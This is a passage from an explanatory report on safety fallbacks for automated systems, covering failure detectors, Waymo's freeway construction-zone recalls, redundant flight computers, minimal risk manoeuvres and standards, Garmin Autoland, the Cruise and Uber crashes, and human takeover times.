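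KnowNo's guarantee depends on the choice of practice scenarios rather than on how accurately the model reports its own uncertainty. This is progress, because developers can control which scenarios they collect. Very low error rates still require many scenarios, however. For a permitted miss rate of ε, the method needs at least 1/ε − 1 scenarios before it can rule out any option, which means 99 scenarios for 1% and 999,999 for one in a million. The guarantee is an average over all scenarios, so the robot could do very well on common requests and badly on a rare, dangerous one. Ren and colleagues also assume that the model has a correct description of the scene and that the robot can carry out the step it chooses.

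Researchers have also applied similar statistics to robots in motion. Xu and colleagues, in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), trained detectors only on successful runs of tasks such as folding a towel. The detector computes a score at each moment of the run and raises an alarm when the score leaves the range typical of successful runs. Conformal prediction lets the developers choose how often a successful run may set off a false alarm. It doesn't limit how often the detector misses a failure, because the training data contains no failures.

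*SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025) also used failed runs. Its detector reads the internal activity of a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and predicts whether the run will fail. The detector performed better than the alternatives tested on tasks absent from its training. Performance on unfamiliar tasks is more relevant to a fallback, since a robot is most likely to need help with a task its makers did not try. Both projects used manipulation tasks in which failures were common enough to count.

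Even a good detector is hard to use when failures are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. If one run in 100 fails, then 1,000 runs produce nine correct alarms, one miss and about 50 false alarms. If one run in 10,000 fails, more than 99% of alarms are false. Raising the alarm threshold would give staff fewer false alarms to handle, but the detector would miss more failures.

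### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

The recall filings of 2026 give a partial count of the times driverless cars on public roads failed to recognise that they needed help. Waymo recalled its software in June after its cars had entered freeway construction zones 13 times, as the company described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for ramp closures that road authorities had planned. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane.

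Elliot Slade was in a Waymo on Highway 101 that month with his fiancée. He told Johns (*Trapped in a haywire Waymo*, 2026) that the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol officer followed, shouting for the Waymo to stop. Slade put the speed at 70 miles an hour, according to The Washington Times (2026). The passengers and the police could see that something was wrong, but none of them could make the car stop.

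In the filing, Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries to cars "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. These causes need different remedies. A car that fails to recognise the zone can detect its error only if a map or a closure notice contradicts its perception. Ranking another hazard above a recognised zone is a planning error, which a better estimate of whether the cones are there would not fix.

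Waymo did not disclose how confident the software was, but driving at speed suggests that it was not acting on much doubt. The June update changed this by making the cars slow down when they detect that they *may* be in a construction zone. The logic is the same as for the asking threshold, but slowing down needs no helper, so it is worth doing at a lower probability of error than a request for help.

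Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The problem returned, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November the company updated its software so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

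Another Waymo encountered a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which patrol cars hold back all lanes so that crews can clear the road ahead. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars, hesitated, and rejoined the queue after officers closed the gap. Potter dates this to 6 November, but Rivers's sequence of events implies 10 November. No closure notice could have warned the car, because the officers created the restriction on the spot. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that even a driver who has never seen a traffic break understands that a police car weaving across the road with its lights on should not be overtaken.

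On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from testing or carrying passengers on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the department called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and cited both the construction zones and the traffic break. To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). By 17 November the company had paused freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

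Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no final remedy, so its cars stayed off freeways. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn. The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

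These misses were rare given how often the cars drove through construction zones. Waymo said in May that its cars safely did so more than 10,000 times a day (SFist, 2026). At that pace, eight incidents in 37 days is about one for every 46,000 passes. The rate on freeways alone must be higher, because the 10,000 presumably include many passes on city streets.

Whether one in 46,000 is rare enough depends on the loss. Suppose one entry in 100 would kill a worker, and that the loss from a death is $10 million. An entry then costs $100,000 on average, so a $2 request for help is worthwhile if the chance of an entry is above one in 50,000. On these invented but plausible figures, asking at every construction zone would roughly break even, at a cost of $20,000 a day, and asking on freeways would clearly be worth it. However, a car can only ask at a zone it knows about. Road agencies already feed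 data on their works into exchanges that connect to vehicles, according to Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, whom Johns quotes. That would help with planned closures like those in Phoenix.

The same figures make a quick fix hard to trust. At eight incidents in 37 days, or one every four or five days, Waymo would need about 139 days of similar freeway driving without an incident to be 95% confident that an update had cut the rate tenfold. Testing on staged closures could shorten the wait. Koopman criticised the company's response to the spring incidents in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, and the autumn incidents strengthen that criticism. Waymo has had a similar problem with stopped school buses. Claims Journal reported that federal investigators are examining an update meant to stop the cars from passing the buses, because most of the violations came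 after Waymo had deployed it.

### Whether the cars asked for help

The June recall filings do not show whether any of the 13 cars requested remote assistance. Waymo's original version, submitted to NHTSA on 17 June, does not mention remote assistance. In the amended version of 2 July, the company listed operational changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" when a car enters a freeway construction zone. The word "more" implies that some capability existed before. The filings also do not show whether a request would have reached a person in time, given that a car at 70 miles an hour covers more than 300 metres in ten seconds.

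Slade posted a video showing that a remote operator had taken over his Waymo before it entered the zone, according to SFist. If so, either the car had asked for help or Waymo's staff had noticed a problem, and the operator then failed to keep the car out. But Waymo says its remote staff do not steer its cars, so the operator may only have been giving advice rather than taking over. The Washington Times reported that Slade also said nobody was picking up while the car drove through the zone, and that a company representative called once it had stopped. Both accounts could be true if the operator had disconnected before the car sped up.

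In their reports on the November filing, Wilkins and Rivers do not mention a request for help either. The remedy depends on whether the cars requested help. If they never did, they need a better trigger for requests. If they did and then drove into the zone, they need a faster or better answer, or a rule that makes them wait for one.

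## Backup equipment and automatic safe stops

A machine that detects a problem often has to act before a person can respond. It can keep operating on backup equipment or bring itself to a safe state.

### Two computers can disagree, three can vote

Suppose a flight computer should move the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose, by 4 degrees, but a fault makes it command 19. With a single computer, the elevator moves 19 degrees. If a second computer commands 4 degrees, comparing the two commands reveals a fault but not which computer has it. Averaging them gives 11.5 degrees, which is wrong whichever computer is right. If a third computer commands 4.1 degrees, the system can use the middle value, 4.1, which keeps the elevator close to the correct position without anyone having to work out which computer failed.

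Let q be the chance that one computer fails during a flight, and assume that the computers fail independently. Three voting computers go wrong only if at least two of them fail, so

chance of losing the vote = 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

If q is 1 in 1,000, this comes to about 3 in a million, more than 300 times lower than for one computer. A pair that only compares its answers has to shut down whenever either computer has a fault. The chance of that is about 2 in 1,000, so the pair stops working about twice as often as a single computer would. But it almost never acts on a wrong command, because both computers would have to make the same mistake at once.

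Voting among three computers is more reliable than using one only if each computer's probability of failure, q, is below ½. At ½ it makes no difference, and above that it makes failure more likely. Without repairs, a voting trio lasts on average five-sixths as long as a single computer, because it fails when the second of its three members does. The shorter life hardly matters to an airline, whose mechanics can replace a failed computer between flights.

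| Arrangement | After one fault | After another fault | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One computer | A wrong command may go out | | Tasks in which a failure does little harm |
| Two computers, compared | The system shuts down | | Machines that can safely stop at once |
| Three computers, voting | The system carries on | The last two disagree and cannot settle it | Tasks that must continue for hours |
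| Two self-checking pairs | The faulty pair goes silent and the other carries on | The second pair goes silent too | Tasks that must continue, without a vote |

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each containing three processors of different makes. In each computer, one processor issues commands while the other two check it. The three computers exchange their proposed commands and each selects the middle value, so the aircraft does not depend on a single voting device. Boeing compiled the source code with three different compilers in case one introduced an error, but all nine processors run the same source code, so a mistake in it could affect all of them. If all three computers fail, the pilots' control movements are sent through simpler electronics that bypass the computers. Cables also connect the pilots' controls to a few control surfaces.

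Even three-way voting can fail if a faulty computer sends different values to its two neighbours, because the healthy computers then vote on different evidence. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that surviving one such fault requires four computers, unless the messages carry signatures that a faulty computer cannot forge.

A driverless car can use only two computers, as Waymo's cars do, because it can stop if they disagree. But one computer can take over from the other only if the faulty one detects its own fault or stops sending output, since disagreement alone doesn't show which one is faulty.

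A driverless car needs spare steering and braking systems because it has no driver to turn the wheel and press the pedal by muscle power when the powered assistance fails. Waymo's cars therefore have second steering and braking systems. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, recommend spare power supplies too, and spares of a different design where possible. They cite nuclear plants, where adding more emergency generators of the same kind did not achieve extremely low failure rates, so operators needed generators of different designs.

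### Carrying on at reduced speed

Spare equipment is often weaker than what it replaces, but a machine can compensate by doing an easier version of its task. Suppose a fault halves the braking of the car in the Simplex example, from 6 to 3 metres per second squared. Stopping from 30 metres a second now takes 150 metres instead of 75. The car can still stop within 75 metres if it drives no faster than √(2 × 3 × 75), or about 21 metres a second, which is less than a third slower.

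HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) recommends a minimum equipment list for each mode of driving, naming the parts that must be free of faults. Airlines use such lists to decide whether an aircraft with a broken part may take off. A car could have one list for motorways at full speed and a shorter one for city streets at 20 miles an hour. After a fault, the software would look for a mode whose list the car still satisfies, and stop the car if there was none.

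Driving slowly on a motorway is itself hazardous, so the reduced mode may only be suitable for reaching the next exit. The main choice in a minimal risk manoeuvre is whether to continue to that exit or stop sooner.

### Choosing where to stop

Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to end its trip early, including a power failure, flash ice and interference by a passenger. The best place to stop depends on the reason and the road. In its glossary entry *Minimal risk condition*, the British standards body BSI says that a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop immediately.

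Choosing where to stop means adding the risk of driving there to the risk of waiting there. Suppose a car standing in a motorway lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision each minute, a car on the shoulder 1 in 100,000, and a car driving with this fault 1 in 10,000. The shoulder is one minute away, the next exit is five minutes away, and a recovery crew needs half an hour. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact size.

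| Where the car stops | Risk while driving there | Risk while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its lane | 0 | 3% | 3% |
| On the shoulder | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Beyond the next exit | 0.05% | Close to 0 | 0.05% |

Stopping on the shoulder is slightly less risky. If the crew needs an hour to arrive, the shoulder's total risk rises to 0.07% and the exit becomes the better choice, so the software should take into account how quickly help can come. A worse fault can reverse the order. If the car can barely detect its surroundings and has a 1 in 20 chance of a collision for each minute it drives, reaching the shoulder carries a 5% risk of collision, and stopping in the lane is the least bad option.

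Kröger and Brettin explored such cases in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts, working through five of the reasons one yes-or-no question at a time. In most cases the car could reach a stop, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design. They therefore asked whether someone should monitor such cars continuously. Because the experts were judging imagined failures, their answers can help identify gaps in a design but can't show how often those gaps would matter.

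### Keeping an escape path ready

A car that has just lost its main computer may be unable to work out how to stop. Planning software can prepare for this by computing, several times a second, both the path the car intends to follow and an escape path that branches off it and ends at a standstill. The car drives the next short stretch of the intended path only if the software has verified an escape path from the end of that stretch. If the software cannot find one in time, the car takes the escape path from the previous round. A car that starts with a verified escape path therefore always has one, by the same reasoning that applies to the recovery region in the Simplex design.

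Verification means checking the escape path against what other road users might do. *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (Pek et al., 2020) describes a method that checks the path against every movement they could legally make. This is far stronger than checking only the most likely movement, but it doesn't cover a driver who runs a red light or a pedestrian thrown into the lane by another car.

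A separate controller for the brakes and steering can store the latest escape path and follow it if the main computer fails. A gentle stop from 30 metres per second, at 3 metres per second squared, takes ten seconds and covers 150 metres. Traffic can change a lot in that time, so the controller should have at least a few sensors of its own.

### ISO 23793-1 and the UN regulation

ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), sets minimum requirements for minimal risk manoeuvres in light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. It divides these manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the shoulder. It gives detailed requirements and tests for the two simplest, braking in a straight line and braking while staying in the lane. Kröger and Brettin describe a second part of the standard, on shoulder stops, as a draft.

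ISO asks for the safest achievable stop, which is usually not the quickest, and accepts that the car may break traffic rules to make it. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the driving system is not allowed to return to normal operation by itself, and Kröger and Brettin note that resuming the trip always requires a person. The standard does not cover how a car detects a failure or decides to begin the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the cases. A car could therefore meet all the standard's requirements and still drive into a closed lane without starting the manoeuvre.

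The global rules that a United Nations forum approved in June 2026 consist of two texts with much the same technical content. One is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Countries that have signed the underlying agreement are expected to begin writing it into national law or explain why they cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. No. 185 is not yet in force in December 2026, because the six-month objection period in the United Nations notice runs until 30 January 2027, although UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month. The European Union already has its own law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). As Kröger and Brettin quote it, a stopped car may move only after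 a self-check or an operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

The UN texts use the term "mitigated" rather than "minimal" risk condition, which is more modest and probably more accurate. They define when a car must reach this condition but not how. Under the proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing.

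Regulators will mostly judge the fallback on the manufacturer's safety case, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and on monitoring after release. A co-chair of the drafting group says in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the rules rely on these more than on pass-or-fail tests. This suits a manoeuvre that depends heavily on circumstances, but it also means that two approved cars may respond quite differently to the same fault. The drafting group has left remote assistance for later, and GlobalAutoRegs says final proposals for the next phase are due by January 2029.

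### Drones, spacecraft and Autoland

A small drone that loses its radio link typically climbs to a preset height, flies back to its starting point and lands. Hovering in place would eventually drain the battery. To return safely, the drone needs a working position signal and a preset height that clears every tree and crane along the route.

Spacecraft have more time. In safe mode, a probe shuts down nonessential systems, points any solar panels at the Sun, and waits for instructions from Earth. NASA's New Horizons did this on 4 July 2015, ten days before it reached Pluto. Its main computer had become overloaded, so its software switched to the backup computer and contacted Earth. Although a message and its reply took nine hours, engineers had the probe ready in time. If the fault had occurred during the flyby, waiting for instructions would have made the probe miss its only chance to observe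 Pluto up close. Engineers had therefore programmed it to recover from faults by itself during the flyby and resume its observations. Safe mode can thus be temporarily unacceptable even when the spacecraft is in no danger.

Garmin's Autoland has to do more than stop the vehicle, because a light aircraft must land first. If the pilot is incapacitated, the system chooses an airport, taking account of weather, fuel and runway length. It then announces the plan over the radio, lands and brakes to a stop. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically.

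Autoland's first emergency use came on 20 December 2025, in a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air built in 1984. The owner had added the system that February, King Air Magazine reported. The aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers, according to McMillin's *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*. At high altitude, a crew without oxygen can lose consciousness within minutes. Autoland activated automatically and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, with no injuries. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quoted an FAA statement that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. The next day, a crew flew the aircraft on to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet, according to Thurber's *King Air B200 Lands after Garmin Autoland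 Activation* (2025).

The pilots, however, were conscious throughout. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that the cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet and that, after some confusion, the pilots left the system on and monitored it because conditions were complex. The landing confirms that Autoland can finish a real flight, but two people were ready to correct it. One success is also far short of the 29 in a row needed to show that Autoland fails less than one time in ten.

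### The Cruise accident of October 2023

An automatic stop can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco, then dragged her along the road while pulling over. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their two reports into a single timeline.

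The robotaxi was empty and waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off while the woman was crossing against her signal on the far side of the junction.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The robotaxi's software predicts that she will clear its lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
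| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 miles an hour |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet in front of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 miles an hour, and its front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
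| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a reduced mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour |

She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

Exponent found that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan and the woman collided, the software had also predicted paths for them that pointed to a collision, but it did not account for possible collisions between other road users.

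The car pulled over because its software had made several errors. It had lost track of the woman, misidentified which part of the car had struck her and misjudged the car's own position, according to Exponent's findings as summarised in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software classified the event as a side impact, for which clearing the lane would have been a reasonable response. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the car's left-hand camera at the time.

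Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Three voting computers running the same software would have reached the same decision to pull over, just as fast. A wheel-slip check cut the manoeuvre short. It detected that the car was not moving properly, but not that someone was under it. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Koopman argues that the Cruise car should have waited briefly for remote staff after the collision, and that someone should know where every pedestrian is before such a car moves again. The timeline supports waiting, because the car stayed still for a twentieth of a second, while staff needed at most five seconds to connect and could see and hear that it had hit someone. Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis blocking San Francisco's streets may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars clear the lane quickly. On a street with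 a 25 mph limit, a minute's wait would have inconvenienced other drivers very little.

A rule to wait after every collision would be harder to defend on a motorway, where another vehicle may hit a stationary car within that minute. The better rule probably depends on the road and the kind of impact, with a strong presumption against moving if the collision might have involved a person.

Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles that November. In the recall notice (NHTSA, 2023), the regulator warned that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise later acknowledged that one of the stated reasons was that it had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the accident.

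### Whether a car in a live lane has reached minimal risk

*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) distinguishes cars that can leave the lane and park from cars that can only stop in their path. It also notes that SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition contains no test of whether a stop is good enough, so a car stopped in the fast lane at night can meet the definition.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society published a proposal to split the term in two. The "attainable" condition is the best the car can reach with whatever still works. The "expected" condition is what a fully working driving system could have reached in the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks or a blizzard blocks the road, no driving system could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane satisfies both. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors and the car can no longer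 detect a path to the shoulder, a stop in the lane satisfies only the attainable condition, and the driving system has failed.

The proposal's best argument is that if any stop the system achieves counts as minimal risk, a car that always halts in its lane when the driver fails to respond would qualify as SAE Level 4. Such a car has long been the standard example of Level 3. The drawback, acknowledged in the proposal, is that someone has to draw a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, and it is unclear which side a brake actuator belongs on.

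A fallback's measured reliability can depend heavily on how success is defined. Suppose that out of 1,000 demands, a car reaches the shoulder 900 times and stops in its lane 100 times. Broken driveshafts or blocked roads cause 40 of the lane stops, and faults in the car's own sensors or software cause the other 60. The probability of failure on demand is zero if every stop counts as a success, 6% if only the lane stops caused by sensors or software count as failures, and 10% if every lane stop does. A manufacturer's figure is therefore of little use to the public without the definition behind it.

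The same ambiguity affects what regulators will learn under the UN rules. Manufacturers must report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition. But in a proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International reads the text as requiring no such report when a car stops in an unsafe place, because the regulation does not define an unsafe place. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE International also proposed guidance that a car leaving its operating limits must aim for a safe location. If both proposals stand, a car will have to aim for a safe location, but its manufacturer will not have to report under this heading that it stopped somewhere unsafe.

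Kröger and Brettin regard a stop in a motorway lane as usually unsafe, but they warn that moving the car again can make matters worse. It may swerve into a faster lane or lose its connection halfway, and nearby drivers may not expect a stationary car to start moving. They suggest keeping automated cars off any road where the only available stop would be unacceptable, even if the cars can drive there well. That would rule out many tunnels and bridges, and some motorways without shoulders. This would be a serious limitation, but robotaxis have already stopped in traffic in San Francisco and Wuhan, and even a road with a shoulder may not have room for a whole fleet to pull over.

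## Handing control to a person at the controls

A car with someone in the driver's seat can prompt that person to drive instead of stopping by itself. Similarly, when an airliner's autopilot switches off, the pilots have to fly the plane. A person aboard doesn't depend on a radio link and can often deal with a problem that no engineer foresaw. But they need time to take over, and they must still be good at a job that the machine usually does.

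### The first ten seconds

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway while its driver reads messages on a phone. The lane markings disappear at some roadworks, and the car issues a takeover request. The driver has to notice the alert, look up, and work out where the lane goes and what the nearby cars are doing. Then they must choose between braking and steering, put down the phone, move their hands and feet to the controls, and act. After that, they still have to settle into steady driving.

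Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the alert or hazard to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. Across 520 sets of test conditions, the average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

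| Difference between test conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | +0.29 seconds |
| Able to anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 second |
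| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. A slow takeover is not necessarily a bad one, because drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seats.

A takeover continues after the driver first moves the wheel. In a simulator experiment reported in *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering.

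*UN Regulation No. 157*, in force since January 2021, covers Level 3 motorway systems. In January 2023, an amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must keep driving for at least ten seconds before starting a minimal risk manoeuvre, unless it has a severe fault.

A car at 130 km/h travels about 360 metres during the ten seconds' notice it gives the driver. A driver who takes over in the average 2.72 seconds has used 98 metres of that, while one who needs 35 seconds to steer steadily has travelled more than a kilometre. The car cannot give ten seconds' notice of a crash it first detects 100 metres ahead, so it has to handle such emergencies itself.

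Ten seconds looks generous when drivers need under three on average to take control. Zhang and colleagues cite one earlier review that called ten seconds adequate and another that judged anything under seven too short for a fully distracted driver. Both reviews drew on fewer than 20 studies.

### The slowest drivers

Whether ten seconds is enough depends on the slowest drivers, and an average takeover time doesn't show how slow they are. Two groups of 100 drivers could both average 3 seconds. In the first, everyone takes between 2 and 4 seconds. In the second, 99 drivers take 2.8 seconds and one, who has dozed off, takes 22.8 seconds. With a ten-second limit, the first group has no failures and the second has a 1% probability of failure on demand.

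Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, and that their averages cannot show how much time is safe. The averages also leave out participants who never responded. Almost all the studies used simulators, in which nobody can get hurt, and only five used a real car.

Individual drivers can take far longer than the averages suggest. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The slowest might have been quicker if they had been given a deadline, but it isn't safe to assume that every driver would take over within ten seconds.

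As with any other layer, demonstrating a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 consecutive successful takeovers. The 129 studies had about 4,500 participants in total, but they were spread over hundreds of different conditions, so the experiments cannot establish that the human layer is this reliable, although it may be.

Some of the studies found that drivers under time pressure reacted fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. Weaver and DeLucia (2022) pooled 51 experiments in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* and examined how well drivers took over as well as how quickly. Drivers who had been doing something else performed worse, especially if the activity, such as watching a screen, used the same abilities as driving.

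Taking over badly may be more dangerous than not taking over. If the driver does nothing, the car can still stop automatically. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds without understanding the situation may switch off the automation and lose that protection.

### Why people are often weak backups

Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, studied why wartime radar operators missed signals. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), observers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. There were 24 double jumps an hour, and observers missed about 15% of them in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. People supervising a reliable machine have a harder task, since they may wait weeks for a signal.

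Level 3 drivers avoid part of this problem because an alert calls them back, but they start each takeover knowing little about the traffic.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. The operator gets little practice but has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than routine work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may require the most investment in training.

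In the layer formula, improving the machine lowers f, the frequency of trouble, but may raise p, the chance that the person fails. If a car needs help once in 1,000 hours and its owner uses the system for 300 hours a year, a takeover request comes about every three years. If better software makes requests ten times rarer, but the driver, now out of practice, is ten times as likely to fail at each one, the accident rate stays the same.

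Overtrust adds to the problem, because each uneventful trip is further evidence that the machine is reliable. The evidence may even be sound. If a machine fails once in 1,000 trips, a driver who stops paying attention to it will usually avoid an accident.

People can also be wrong about what the machine is doing. In July 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 approached San Francisco believing that the automatic throttle would maintain their speed. Their earlier actions had put it in a mode that did not control speed. The aircraft slowed and struck a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died. A car that offers Level 3 on motorways and Level 2 elsewhere can cause similar confusion, because the steering wheel moves by itself in both modes but the driver may look away only in Level 3.

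### Skill loss and the colonoscopy study

Medicine provides some of the most direct evidence on whether experts lose skills they hand to a machine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. The centres used the software only on some days, so the researchers could see how doctors who had got used to it performed without it.

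The study compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced the software with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed them, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The Hospitalist reported that detection fell at all four centres, by widely varying amounts.

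The comparison was not randomised. The later patients were younger and more often male, and although Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, other differences could remain. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season or a trend over time might explain part of the drop. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed. Three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

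A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
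|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases among the inexperienced doctors. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, so a loss that large looks unlikely among the Norwegian doctors.

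The two results may be compatible. The software never helped the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they had less reason to rely on it. The Polish doctors also kept switching between assisted and unassisted days, so their situation was closer to that of someone who backs up a machine. Skill loss within a few months is possible but not established. Such a loss would matter to any expert who must take over from a machine, including a surgeon whose robot fails.

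### Tempe, March 2018

Uber was testing an automated Volvo at night in Tempe, Arizona, with one operator in the driver's seat, when the car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's approach from its data and interior camera.

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
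| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", losing its record of her movement each time | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and withholds braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
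| About 1 | Still withholding braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gentle slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph | |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. She had been streaming a television show on a phone, and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

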